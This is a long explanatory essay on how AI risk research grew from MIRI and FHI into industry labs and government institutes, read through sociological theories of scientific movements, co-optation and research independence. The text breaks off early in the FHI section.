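# How AI risk research moved from small nonprofits into industry labs and governments

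## What a scientific movement is, and how to judge its independence

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. Most of its researchers call it AI safety. Alignment is the part of the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

Around 2000, a handful of people worked on AI risk at one small American charity funded by donations. Over the following years, university centres and other small nonprofits took up the subject, and a few wealthy donors funded it. Today the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have departments for it, and the British and American governments have set up institutes that test new models for dangerous abilities. One could describe this history as the success of an idea or as companies and governments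 hiring their critics. Deciding which description is right, or which parts of each, requires an account of how research movements normally grow and a standard for judging whether they remain independent.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk in ways that do not fit this definition. It would include work on biased hiring software as fully as work on machines that resist being switched off. The tradition that links the charity to the government institutes is narrower. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who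 wrote about AI as a threat to human existence, and then to a technical agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

### Six features of a movement

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, supplied a vocabulary for histories of this kind. Their article is still a standard text: the University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026* (2026) has it in the same group as Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A scientific/intellectual movement, or SIM, is in their sense a collective effort to advance a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They give such movements six features:

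1. A movement has a more or less coherent programme, and its core members consciously work towards it, even while they quarrel over the details.
2. The programme goes against what most people in the field regard as proper work.
3. The movement is political, in the plain sense that it wants jobs, attention and money to go to different people.
4. Its members organise and act together. Scattered individuals who happen to agree do not make a movement.
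5. It lasts for a limited time.
6. Its aims may be of very different kinds: a neglected topic, a new theory, a new method, a new boundary between fields.

A scientific movement differs from ordinary research mainly in the resistance it meets. If nobody objects to a group's ideas, the group doesn't need a movement, as explained in a reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023).

*Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, 2025) examines a recent example from biology, the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, whose supporters think that standard evolutionary theory gives too much weight to genes and too little to organisms and their surroundings. The supporters met in Altenberg, Austria, in 2008 and published a joint volume in 2010. They reached a wider audience in 2014, when *Nature* ran a debate on whether evolutionary theory needed a rethink. The Royal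 Society and the British Academy held a meeting on the subject in 2016, and opponents reportedly wrote to the Royal Society that it might as well let homeopathy advocates organise one.

AI risk research has the same features. It had a programme and an organisation early on, and it asked the AI profession to worry about something most of its members did not. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Ahmed and colleagues, instead uses the term "epistemic community" for people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines how this community sustains itself through online forums, career programmes and policy advocacy. That term is compatible with "movement", which adds that the members want something from people who disagree with them.

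### Four conditions of success

Frickel and Gross go on to offer four propositions about when movements arise and succeed, each with an "other things being equal" attached.

Frickel and Gross argue that a movement is more likely to arise when scholars of high standing are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field. Because open dissent can ruin a career, they do not believe that people risk it merely to get ahead. They look instead for a real grievance, which established scholars are in the safest position to act on. Younger scholars with good connections are the next most likely to act, since they have the contacts but not yet the protection of high standing. One of the article's examples is ethnomethodology, the study of how ordinary people make sense of everyday life, which grew out of Harold Garfinkel's opposition to Talcott Parsons, then the dominant figure in American sociology.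 Newcomers can also bring grievances. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on the theory, mentions the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not match their own experience.

AI risk research fits this proposition badly. Frickel and Gross have in mind dissenters who work inside the field they want to change. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but Yudkowsky had no university position, and his charity had no standing in AI research to lose. Outsiders risk little by dissenting, but they later have trouble getting people to listen.

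The proposition about resources bears most directly on the move into companies and governments. It holds that movements succeed more often when conditions outside their control give them access to the resources they need. Frickel and Gross use the term "opportunity structure" for the jobs, money, prestige and organisations open to a movement at a given time. Members have to teach, publish, apply for grants and pay the rent, and a movement that cannot help them do so loses them. Money and chances to publish matter most. Prestige is also scarce, because a field can attend to only a few positions at once, so one group may take nearly all of it and leave little for its rivals. One of the failed movements they discuss is "psychologism" in early twentieth-century German philosophy, roughly the attempt to found logic and philosophy on psychology. That dispute was partly about jobs, and in 1913 more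 than a hundred philosophers in the German-speaking countries signed a petition against giving any more chairs of philosophy to experimental psychologists.

The next factor is access to recruitment settings, the places where members repeatedly meet possible recruits. Frickel and Gross call these micromobilization contexts, and their examples are laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments, especially those with graduate students. People usually join a contentious programme after long contact with someone already in it, rather than because they read one article, and a member in an influential position in such a setting can bring in many others. A single setting can greatly advance a programme. T. H. Morgan's fruit fly genetics is one of the successes Frickel and Gross draw on, and his small laboratory at Columbia University trained several of the next generation's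 leading geneticists.

Frickel and Gross's last proposition is that members have to frame their ideas to fit the concerns of the people they want to win over. Members do this in four ways. They appeal to the kind of thinker recruits already believe they are, define who "we" are, tell a history that includes founders, and position themselves in relation to their competitors. Veigl and colleagues found that supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis do all four. The supporters claim the developmental biologist Conrad Waddington as a neglected forefather and describe the standard theory as a later, more rigid form of an older and more open tradition. They also present themselves as pluralists and their opponents as people who police the field. Their main research project included a part on the history of the idea, but that part had produced no publications when Veigl and colleagues wrote.

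Frickel and Gross define a movement's success as gaining followers, prestige and some degree of institutional stability. A movement ends when it disappears or turns into something more settled, such as a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline. Their definition of success doesn't consider whether the movement's ideas are true. They follow a tradition in the sociology of knowledge that uses social processes to explain why people accept an idea, whatever its merits. A movement about AI risk could therefore succeed completely by this standard without making anyone safer.

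They also expected movements to succeed through universities, where most scholars worked. According to *R5*, they held that a movement's members must sooner or later occupy secure academic posts. This was a sensible expectation in 2005, because a tenured professor can hold an unpopular view for thirty years and train students who will continue to hold it.

AI risk research developed differently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, shedding its baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. AI research, the field they hoped to influence, was leaving universities too. As Transformer points out, a university laboratory could have afforded the work that led to GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI did it, in 2018. Company and government jobs certainly count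 as resources, but it is much less clear that they provide the institutional stability Frickel and Gross had in mind. A company can quickly close a department and a new minister can rewrite an institute's mission, but nobody has that power over a whole discipline.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the phrase "general theory" because Frickel and Gross list conditions that help or hinder movements but say little about how particular institutions and networks worked in particular cases. Their proposition that resources make success more likely also comes close to being true by definition if success consists partly in stable posts and resources consist largely of posts. The framework is useful for identifying which conditions to examine, but poor at showing which of several helpful conditions made the difference.

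### The movement consults the theorist

In July 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel. Muehlhauser was then head of the original charity, which had been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Neither man mentions AI in the interview, MIRI's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). But Muehlhauser summarised the six features and the four propositions for the charity's readers, then asked who, apart from other sociologists, might apply results like these to real problems.

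Frickel answered that the theory was still being developed as a recipe for building and sustaining collective action among experts. He thought its most obvious users would be academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. It might especially help scientists who believe that the best new ideas drive science, a belief he thought largely mistaken. In his view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. His example was the American debate on climate change, where those who deny the problem saw the need to organise before scientists did and were very successful in blocking policy, while scientists went on refining their data. The example also shows, uncomfortably for anyone who wants such a recipe, that it can work for a bad cause.

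The interview shows that by 2014 the head of MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field, was interested in how growth might be brought about deliberately, though it doesn't show that MIRI acted on the theory. Funders and organisers later used the term "field-building" for deliberate spending on training, careers, meetings and organisations to enlarge a research field. The sociology of movements is slightly awkward to apply to a movement whose members know it. When they set up a fellowship or choose a more respectable name for their subject, they may be following the propositions as well as confirming them.

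When Muehlhauser asked about later work, Frickel said that other scholars had mostly added to the theory rather than attacked it. Two of the additions are relevant to AI. Mikaila Arthur (2009) gave more weight to social movements outside the university that press for change within it, and effective altruism is arguably one of these. Tom Waidzunas (2013) applied the idea of an opportunity structure to experts who work outside the academy. Frickel and colleagues had also begun to write about "shadow mobilization", his term for the ways experts enter social movements.

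He cautioned that a case study gives rich detail about a single instance but by design does not yield general knowledge. Taken alone, it reveals little about the wider political and institutional forces that produce movements and determine how they end. He wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and kinds of institution, and long historical series like those that researchers studying protest have compiled from newspaper reports. New interdisciplinary social sciences seemed to him to cluster in the 1930s, when social psychology and criminology emerged, and again in the 1970s, with women's studies and African American studies, but he called this evidence far from comprehensive. He thought that counting journal articles and automatically sorting them by topic might help, once somebody had worked out how to identify movements systematically.

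The warning applies with some force to AI risk research. Comparing a charity, a company and a government institute reveals more than studying any one of them alone. But they are not independent trials, because they have hired one another's people, have often drawn on the same few donors, and all faced the same sudden improvement in language models.

### Co-optation and undone science

Frickel and Gross recognised that a movement trades some autonomy for the resources it accepts, and they included this trade-off in their idea of an opportunity structure. But none of their four propositions covers what happens to a programme after a powerful organisation has hired the people who wrote it. Explaining that requires two further ideas.

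Co-optation is the older of the two ideas. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in the American South. He found that the agency brought outsiders into its own structure to head off threats to its existence, and that it did so in two quite different ways. In formal co-optation, it gave people visible seats and a share of the responsibility but little power. In informal co-optation, it quietly let groups strong enough to hurt it shape its policy, which is how the region's established farm interests changed what the agency did. Later writers have often kept only the formal kind. The sociologist William Gamson, for example, defined co-optation as challengers gaining access to policymaking without getting any change in policy.

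Selznick's version is more useful for AI because it leaves open who changes whom. If a company hires a well-known critic to lead a safety team, the appointment looks the same from outside whether the critic can stop the release of a dangerous model or only write a report about it. Even if the company acts in good faith, the critic may get a salary, colleagues and computing power, and find after two years that the team has changed no decisions. To tell the two cases apart, one has to find a decision, preferably an expensive one, that changed because the team objected.

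Frickel and five colleagues used the term "undone science" in a 2010 article for research that people outside powerful institutions want, and expect to be of wide benefit, but that nobody with resources carries out. One of their cases is air pollution near petrochemical plants. Residents wanted to know about the short, sharp peaks, when they felt ill, while regulators relied on averages over longer periods. Both sets of measurements could be accurate, but only the peaks answered the residents' question. The term is best kept for research that someone has asked for, since plenty of other research is undone simply because nobody has thought of it or because it is too hard.

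*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a claim of this kind about AI. It argues that the AI safety movement is poorly placed to address anti-Black harm, and it proposes a mechanism. Companies publish frameworks that list the catastrophic dangers they will test for. The frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and the tests shape which research gets funded and published. If this is right, a company can narrow the research agenda of a whole field, including people it does not employ, without forbidding anything. The mechanism is plausible, but the movement was preoccupied with catastrophe long before any company had a framework, so the companies may have inherited the narrow agenda. Showing that they caused it would require finding questions that researchers were pursuing before the frameworks and dropped afterwards.

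### Five questions about independence

"Independent" is a word that nearly every research organisation applies to itself. It becomes more useful when one breaks it up into questions with separate answers:

1. Who pays?
2. Who can dismiss the researcher?
3. Who grants access to the thing under study, which in AI means the models?
4. Who decides on publication?
5. Who picks the question?

The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis is a good case for asking who pays for a movement, because its funding was controversial. Around the time of the 2016 meeting, its leading supporters won a $7.5 million grant from a single funder, the John Templeton Foundation, which gives away about $150 million a year and has an interest in bringing science and religion together. It had become known in the early 2000s that the foundation had supported researchers who later became prominent advocates of intelligent design,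 though it has since distanced itself from that view. Opponents accused the group of taking money from a dubious source.

The other answers are more reassuring. All 14 of the researchers whom Veigl and colleagues formally interviewed were tenured professors, whom a foundation cannot dismiss, though it can refuse them the next grant. No single owner controls access to evolving organisms. Scientific journals decide what to publish, and a hostile reviewer probably had more power over these papers than the foundation did. The supporters had set out their programme in 2008 and 2010, years before the grant, so the foundation did not have to suggest research questions to them. But a donor can alter a field without interfering with its grantees, by choosing which of many existing programmes to fund. In this case, the foundation's $7.5 million let the programme coordinate its research and become far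 more visible.

In a drug trial sponsored by a pharmaceutical company, the physician in charge may have a permanent hospital post, as secure as any of those professorships. But the company supplies the drug, often designs the trial, may hold the data, and may have a contractual right to review the manuscript. Even when the physician's job is secure, a trial that tests the new drug only against a placebo can report every number correctly and still leave doctors not knowing whether the drug is better than the one they already prescribe.

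AI risk research is often more like the drug trial than evolutionary biology, because the newest models belong to the companies that make them. Even a tenured professor with a private fortune cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, while an employee of the developer may be able to examine it every day but not publish the result. It therefore makes little sense to add the five answers up into a score, because a bad answer to one question can cancel good answers to the other four. Which question has this effect depends on the research.

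Researchers who are independent of companies may still not think independently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from the study by Ahmed and colleagues: the AI safety community is close-knit, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has a great deal of influence on policy for its size. People who read the same forums and apply to the same donors can reach the same conclusions without pressure from an employer. It would be a mistake to treat the early, donor-funded years as a period of freedom followed only by decline.

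### Telling a new agenda from a new address

When researchers move from a charity to a company and their work changes, the company is often not the cause, or at least not a proven one. There are two reasons for this.

People choose their employers, so a change of mind can come before a change of job. Someone who has lost interest in abstract theory and wants to run experiments on large models, for example, will go where those models are. The dates of drafts, talks and grant applications can help show which change came first. Published agendas can also help, by providing a baseline. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), scalable oversight of systems too complex to check by hand, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. One can then check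 which of these problems the paper's readers went on to study, where they worked, and which problems they dropped.

Researchers in charities and universities also turned to capable language models after these appeared. Comparing researchers' work before and after they changed employers is therefore weak evidence of the employer's influence unless they are also compared with similar researchers who stayed. If both groups dropped a topic at about the same time, the employer is a poor explanation.

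The strongest evidence would come from a change of owner, donor or minister that leaves nearly everything else in place, including the staff, the building and the generation of models. If the research questions then change within months, it is hard to attribute the change to the technology or the researchers' own tastes. Unwelcome results are also informative. A safety team that publishes a finding that delays its employer's product shows that it can publish against its employer's interests, which no statement of principles can show. The absence of such findings is harder to interpret, since the team may have found nothing, not looked, or found something and not published it.

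A move can also improve research, and the test for this is similar. One would look for work that nobody could have done at the researchers' previous institutions, such as an experiment on a model before its release, and ask whether it answered a question that people had posed before the company had an interest in the answer. Articles and their topics, which Frickel hoped to use for his own comparisons, will provide only some of the evidence, because a project that an employer stops usually leaves no article. For those projects, one depends on internal documents, what people say after they resign, and outsiders who remember what they asked for.

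## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: research paid for by a few donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, on 27 July according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. The founders wanted to quickly build AI smarter than any human. MIRI explained long afterwards that they had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. If that were true, safety research would be unnecessary and every year of delay would be a loss.

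Yudkowsky then examined what values such a system would have and concluded that he had been completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to what it called the Friendly AI problem, now known as alignment. Open Philanthropy, later its largest funder, found that the institute had written about the problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. The institute could drop its founding aim easily because it was a charity with no product or investors. A company that reached the same conclusion would have had to shut down or convince itself that it could continue safely.

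### Blogs, summits and workshops

MIRI had no graduate students and no laboratory, so it had to create its own recruitment settings, and from about 2006 to 2012 this was its main work. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. According to MIRI's own history, the posts led to the community blog LessWrong. They later became a book. Much of the writing was about how to think, with AI as one subject among several. This probably helped MIRI recruit, because readers could come for an essay on probability, argue in the comments for a year, and then hear the case for AI risk from people whose judgement they already trusted. The blog also flattered readers who took pride in reasoning carefully, much as Frickel and Gross would expect of a movement's framing.

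The Singularity Summit reached people with more money and standing. MIRI started this annual conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and it covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI. Two of DeepMind's founders spoke there in 2010. Thiel also gave the institute money, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

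From 2013 MIRI ran workshops at which researchers from various backgrounds worked together on open problems in alignment, and it paid for groups in other countries to hold their own. The workshops most resembled the university laboratories in Frickel and Gross's account, because newcomers worked beside people who already believed in the research. A blog could interest people in the subject, but a workshop was a better way to find out whether they could prove theorems.

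### Logical induction

In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, known as Agent Foundations, which listed problems for the workshops to work on. The agenda concerns idealised agents, which are reasoners described mathematically, whether or not anyone could build them. Part of it is decision theory, including the question of what an agent should choose when another agent can predict its choice. Another part is logical uncertainty, or how sure a reasoner should be of mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Yudkowsky compared the state of alignment to an attempt to land on the Moon before anyone had discovered Newtonian mechanics, when designing the rocket should not be the first step.

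In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), a reviewer gave a good example of logical uncertainty, using the decimal digit of pi at position 10 to the power of 100. Nobody knows this digit, and a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. But standard probability theory allows only zero or one, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and the theory assumes a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows.

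By early 2016 MIRI's researchers had two partial answers. One method kept probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two statements that could not both be true never added up to more than one. The other learned from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of pi, it would treat 3 and 5 as equally likely at some distant position. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, described neither as particularly compelling alone in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He was interested that the simple ways of getting the two properties did not work together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues published later that year.

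Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. For every mathematical statement there is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is proved true and nothing if it is proved false. Each day a slow but reliable theorem-prover adds to the stock of proofs, and the reasoner posts a price for every share, equal to the probability it assigns to the statement. Traders are computer programs that must run reasonably fast, and they can buy or sell at those prices. A trader beats the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can beat the market.

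Both desired properties follow from this one condition. Suppose shares for the ten possible values of a digit together cost 90 cents. A trader can buy the whole set, collect a dollar when the digit becomes known, and keep 10 cents without risk. If the market allowed this forever, the trader's gains would grow without limit, so the ten prices must eventually add up to a dollar. Now suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stays at 20 cents for one digit after another, all too far out for any trader to compute in time. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells a share on each digit receives 20 cents and pays out 10 on average. These gains would also grow without limit, so the price must eventually settle at 10 cents, which is the sensible person's answer.

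Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and it guarantees only that its probabilities eventually become reasonable, with no limit on how long that takes. Still, it does what they wanted. MIRI described it as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to conjectures that "outpaces deduction", meaning that it can do so before a proof is found. Two well-known mathematics and computing blogs discussed the work.

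Few academics took the work further. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) said that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to, since its point was "deconfusion", his word for becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Soares complained that AI had no venue for reporting that one had become a little less confused about something. This was an obstacle for anyone who needed publications to get a job. Meanwhile, neural networks were improving quickly without any such theory, and a student who learned to train them had a choice of employers. In Frickel and Gross's terms, MIRI offered an interesting programme with almost no opportunity structure outside its own office.

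### The 2016 review

In 2015 MIRI spent $1.65 million, slightly more than it took in. Much of its money came from individuals. Soares (2015) reported that 263 donors gave $631,957 in that summer's fundraiser, the largest MIRI had run. Such donors can seldom check proofs, and most people who could had never heard of the institute. Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant, therefore organised its own version of peer review.

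MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, favouring work by newer researchers, as the funder had asked. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the first four among themselves so that each paper had two readers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed these papers as anonymous outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda mattered for safety. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a full day.

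According to Open Philanthropy's summary, reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Its staff compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought the lack of a supervisor was important, since a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison is about as direct a measure as we could hope to have of what MIRI lost by working outside a university, although it rests on the impressions of a few people.

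One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better. They had made a theorem-proving program reason about proofs in its own logic, and about proofs concerning those proofs, to any chosen depth. Gödel's theorems prevent a logic like this from proving its own consistency, so they had each level assume slightly more than the level it checks. The outside reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers respected the work, but neither expected real AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems.

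"Inductive Coherence", one of the two forerunners of logical induction, drew more fundamental criticism. A professor pointed out that its algorithm was hopelessly slow and that a user who stopped it early would probably have no way to tell how far the current answer was from the final one. An adviser argued that this was a safety problem, because a system could satisfy the paper's definition while currently assigning certainty to something false, as long as more computing time would correct the error. For safety, the adviser preferred a system that misses some patterns but accurately estimates its own uncertainty. After a quick look at a few more of the researchers' papers, the professor also wrote that "they have no real computer science sensibilities".

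The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. They had a stake in the question. As MIRI (2016) noted, all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a rival agenda based on machine learning, and Amodei and Olah worked at OpenAI and Google. But the professors had no such stake and were generally no more enthusiastic, and ten years later the leading AI systems are all built with deep learning.

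Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 for one year, which was still the largest grant MIRI had received. Its reasons had little to do with the papers. It doubted its own ability to judge them, wanted the field to include people who expected standard methods to fail, and thought MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem so early. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. This could be because the work takes years to appreciate, or because people come to like work they have spent years on.

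In reply, MIRI called the criticisms generally reasonable and said that it had predicted most of them. Soares conceded that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples. He was less troubled by the slow algorithm, because he was comparing it with ideal methods of reasoning that no computer can carry out. He thought the real disagreement was over two of his other beliefs, that it would be very hard to align a system smarter than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could still change which kind of AI arrived first. MIRI would soon devote most of its effort to work that depended on the second belief.

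### A larger budget and a larger donor

In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. One reason was that it had made other grants in the field by then, so a large one would look less like an endorsement. The other was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher, which seems to have helped MIRI's finances more than any paper it had published. Open Philanthropy said that it was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

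| Year | Spending | Money received or held |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | $631,957 from 263 donors in the summer fundraiser |
| 2016 | $1.8–2 million (forecast) | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy; $300,000 from Blake Borgeson |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy; $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund; about $1.1 million from others |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (forecast) | $16 million in reserve; no formal fundraiser |

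Small donors kept giving, and MIRI (2018) reported $946,981 from 345 of them in that year's fundraiser. But Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget. In 2020, when the institute had about 30 employees, Open Philanthropy supplied more than two thirds of the support listed in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Its grants to MIRI totaled more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

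A donor on this scale could have chosen MIRI's research questions, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy had made clear that it preferred work on machine learning. MIRI had announced a second agenda, on machine learning, that May. But from 2017 its main new effort was to develop a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step correction of errors by which neural networks learn. Open Philanthropy's grants still grew. This is good evidence that the funder let the researchers choose their questions, though nobody knows what they would have done if it had refused to renew its support.

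### Research kept private

In November 2018 Soares announced that most results of MIRI's new work would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. He did say that the researchers were looking for new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent, and that they wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that mathematicians tend to like.

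He argued, in part, that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which insights will. Some discoveries resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed limits on the error, which makes computers safer to rely on but no faster, while others resemble probability theory, which was developed for other purposes but was central to the discovery of machine learning. He also said that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole areas of thought in case they found something dangerous, and that they reported thinking more freely in private.

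Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks: fewer recruits, less outside criticism, and donors who could not see what they were paying for. He expected MIRI to face most of these in full. He said MIRI had not adopted such a policy earlier partly because it had less money then. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least produce data about the policy's consequences.

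The research produced rather little. Soares had written in 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later, in MIRI's 2020 update, he reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the theory was wrong. Nobody outside MIRI had seen the research, so nobody outside could help him decide. There were also no published papers to warn other researchers off the same approach, as there would be after a failed programme in an ordinary field.

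MIRI continued Agent Foundations, which it had pursued in parallel and more openly, on a small scale. Some MIRI staff also studied machine learning. Evan Hubinger, who later moved to Anthropic, spent part of 2020 comparing eleven proposals for making advanced AI safe. The failure of MIRI's research was therefore the failure of its private programme of 2017. Logical induction did not fail, although it has not yet made any AI system safer.

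The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity with no product to protect, was free to publish whatever it liked but chose to publish very little. This matters for judging later cases, because people often take unpublished safety research as a sign that a company is protecting its product.

### From research to advocacy

MIRI began to reduce its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities. MIRI said it changed course because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected. Its goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI (2024) called a catastrophe on the scale of extinction "extremely likely" without a government effort to suspend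 such research.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed with the inference in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was where MIRI had most to offer in the longer run. A reader who commented on the announcement estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. This objection is serious because MIRI had recruited largely through its own blog and workshops, and researchers who learned to think from the same essays are likely to get stuck on the same problems.

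The new strategy also put MIRI's funding at risk. In 2024 MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had paid for mathematics would pay for campaigning. It could afford to find out because it had two years of expenses in reserve, helped by a good year on the stock market. After its 2025 fundraiser, its first since 2019 and its largest ever, it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that its reserves had roughly tripled. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, so MIRI still depended heavily on the same fortune as before, even though its programme had changed almost completely.

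By December 2025, MIRI (2025) said it had two teams, one for communications and one for governance. The governance researchers had drafted an international agreement and were studying an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that September. Soares was still making the case to general readers in 2026, for instance in his essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI. It is hard to say how much MIRI contributed to these bills, because many better-known people were also warning of extinction by then.

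### A movement without eminent founders

MIRI began without the eminent dissenters described in Frickel and Gross's first proposition, and it lasted because it found donors who would give without the profession's approval. Wealthy outsiders can evidently take the place of such dissenters at the start of a movement, at least when the early work needs little more than salaries.

Donors could pay for MIRI's research, but they were less help in persuading people. Open Philanthropy believed in 2016 that the way MIRI talked about alignment had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it, and had made some reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with the institute. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, spoke publicly about the danger, and MIRI called their statements pivotal. Dissent by high-status scientists therefore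 doesn't explain how the movement began, but it explains fairly well when the profession started to listen.

Soares offered a different explanation in 2018, arguing that machine learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only once its main proponents had clarified their own concepts, because good scientists can recognize nonsense. Frickel would have doubted this, since he had told MIRI's previous director that scientists overrate the power of good ideas. Both may be partly right. Hinton and Bengio could hardly have endorsed an argument that nobody had yet made clear, but Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had set it out in 2014, and much of the profession was still unpersuaded in 2023.

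Because MIRI did not depend on universities, it could work on alignment in 2003, when they would probably not have paid anyone to do so. Its independence from frontier labs also lets it campaign today for their closure, which a lab would not pay its own staff to do. Its charitable status limits its political activity, and it leaves some of that work to allied organisations. The more lasting drawback of its independence was a shortage of machine learning skills. In 2016 Open Philanthropy found that only one member of MIRI's staff, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning. When large language models made it possible to test ideas about alignment by experiment, most of the people who could run those experiments worked elsewhere.

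## Oxford, Berkeley and the search for academic standing

A university could give AI risk research the respectability that MIRI's donors could not. In 2005 Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford, argued for creating an institute there to study humanity's long-term prospects. The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, its largest gift at the time. A small part of it was enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom named the institute the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and it lasted nearly nineteen years.

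### An institute inside a philosophy faculty

FHI began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One of them, Anders Sandberg, stayed to the end and wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that money was so short in the early years that the staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement. Later Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid for one on whether insurers who rely on the same few catastrophe models might all fail together. Faculty members on appointment panels also wanted to hire people whose work they could recognise as academic.

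Under these constraints, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the mission.

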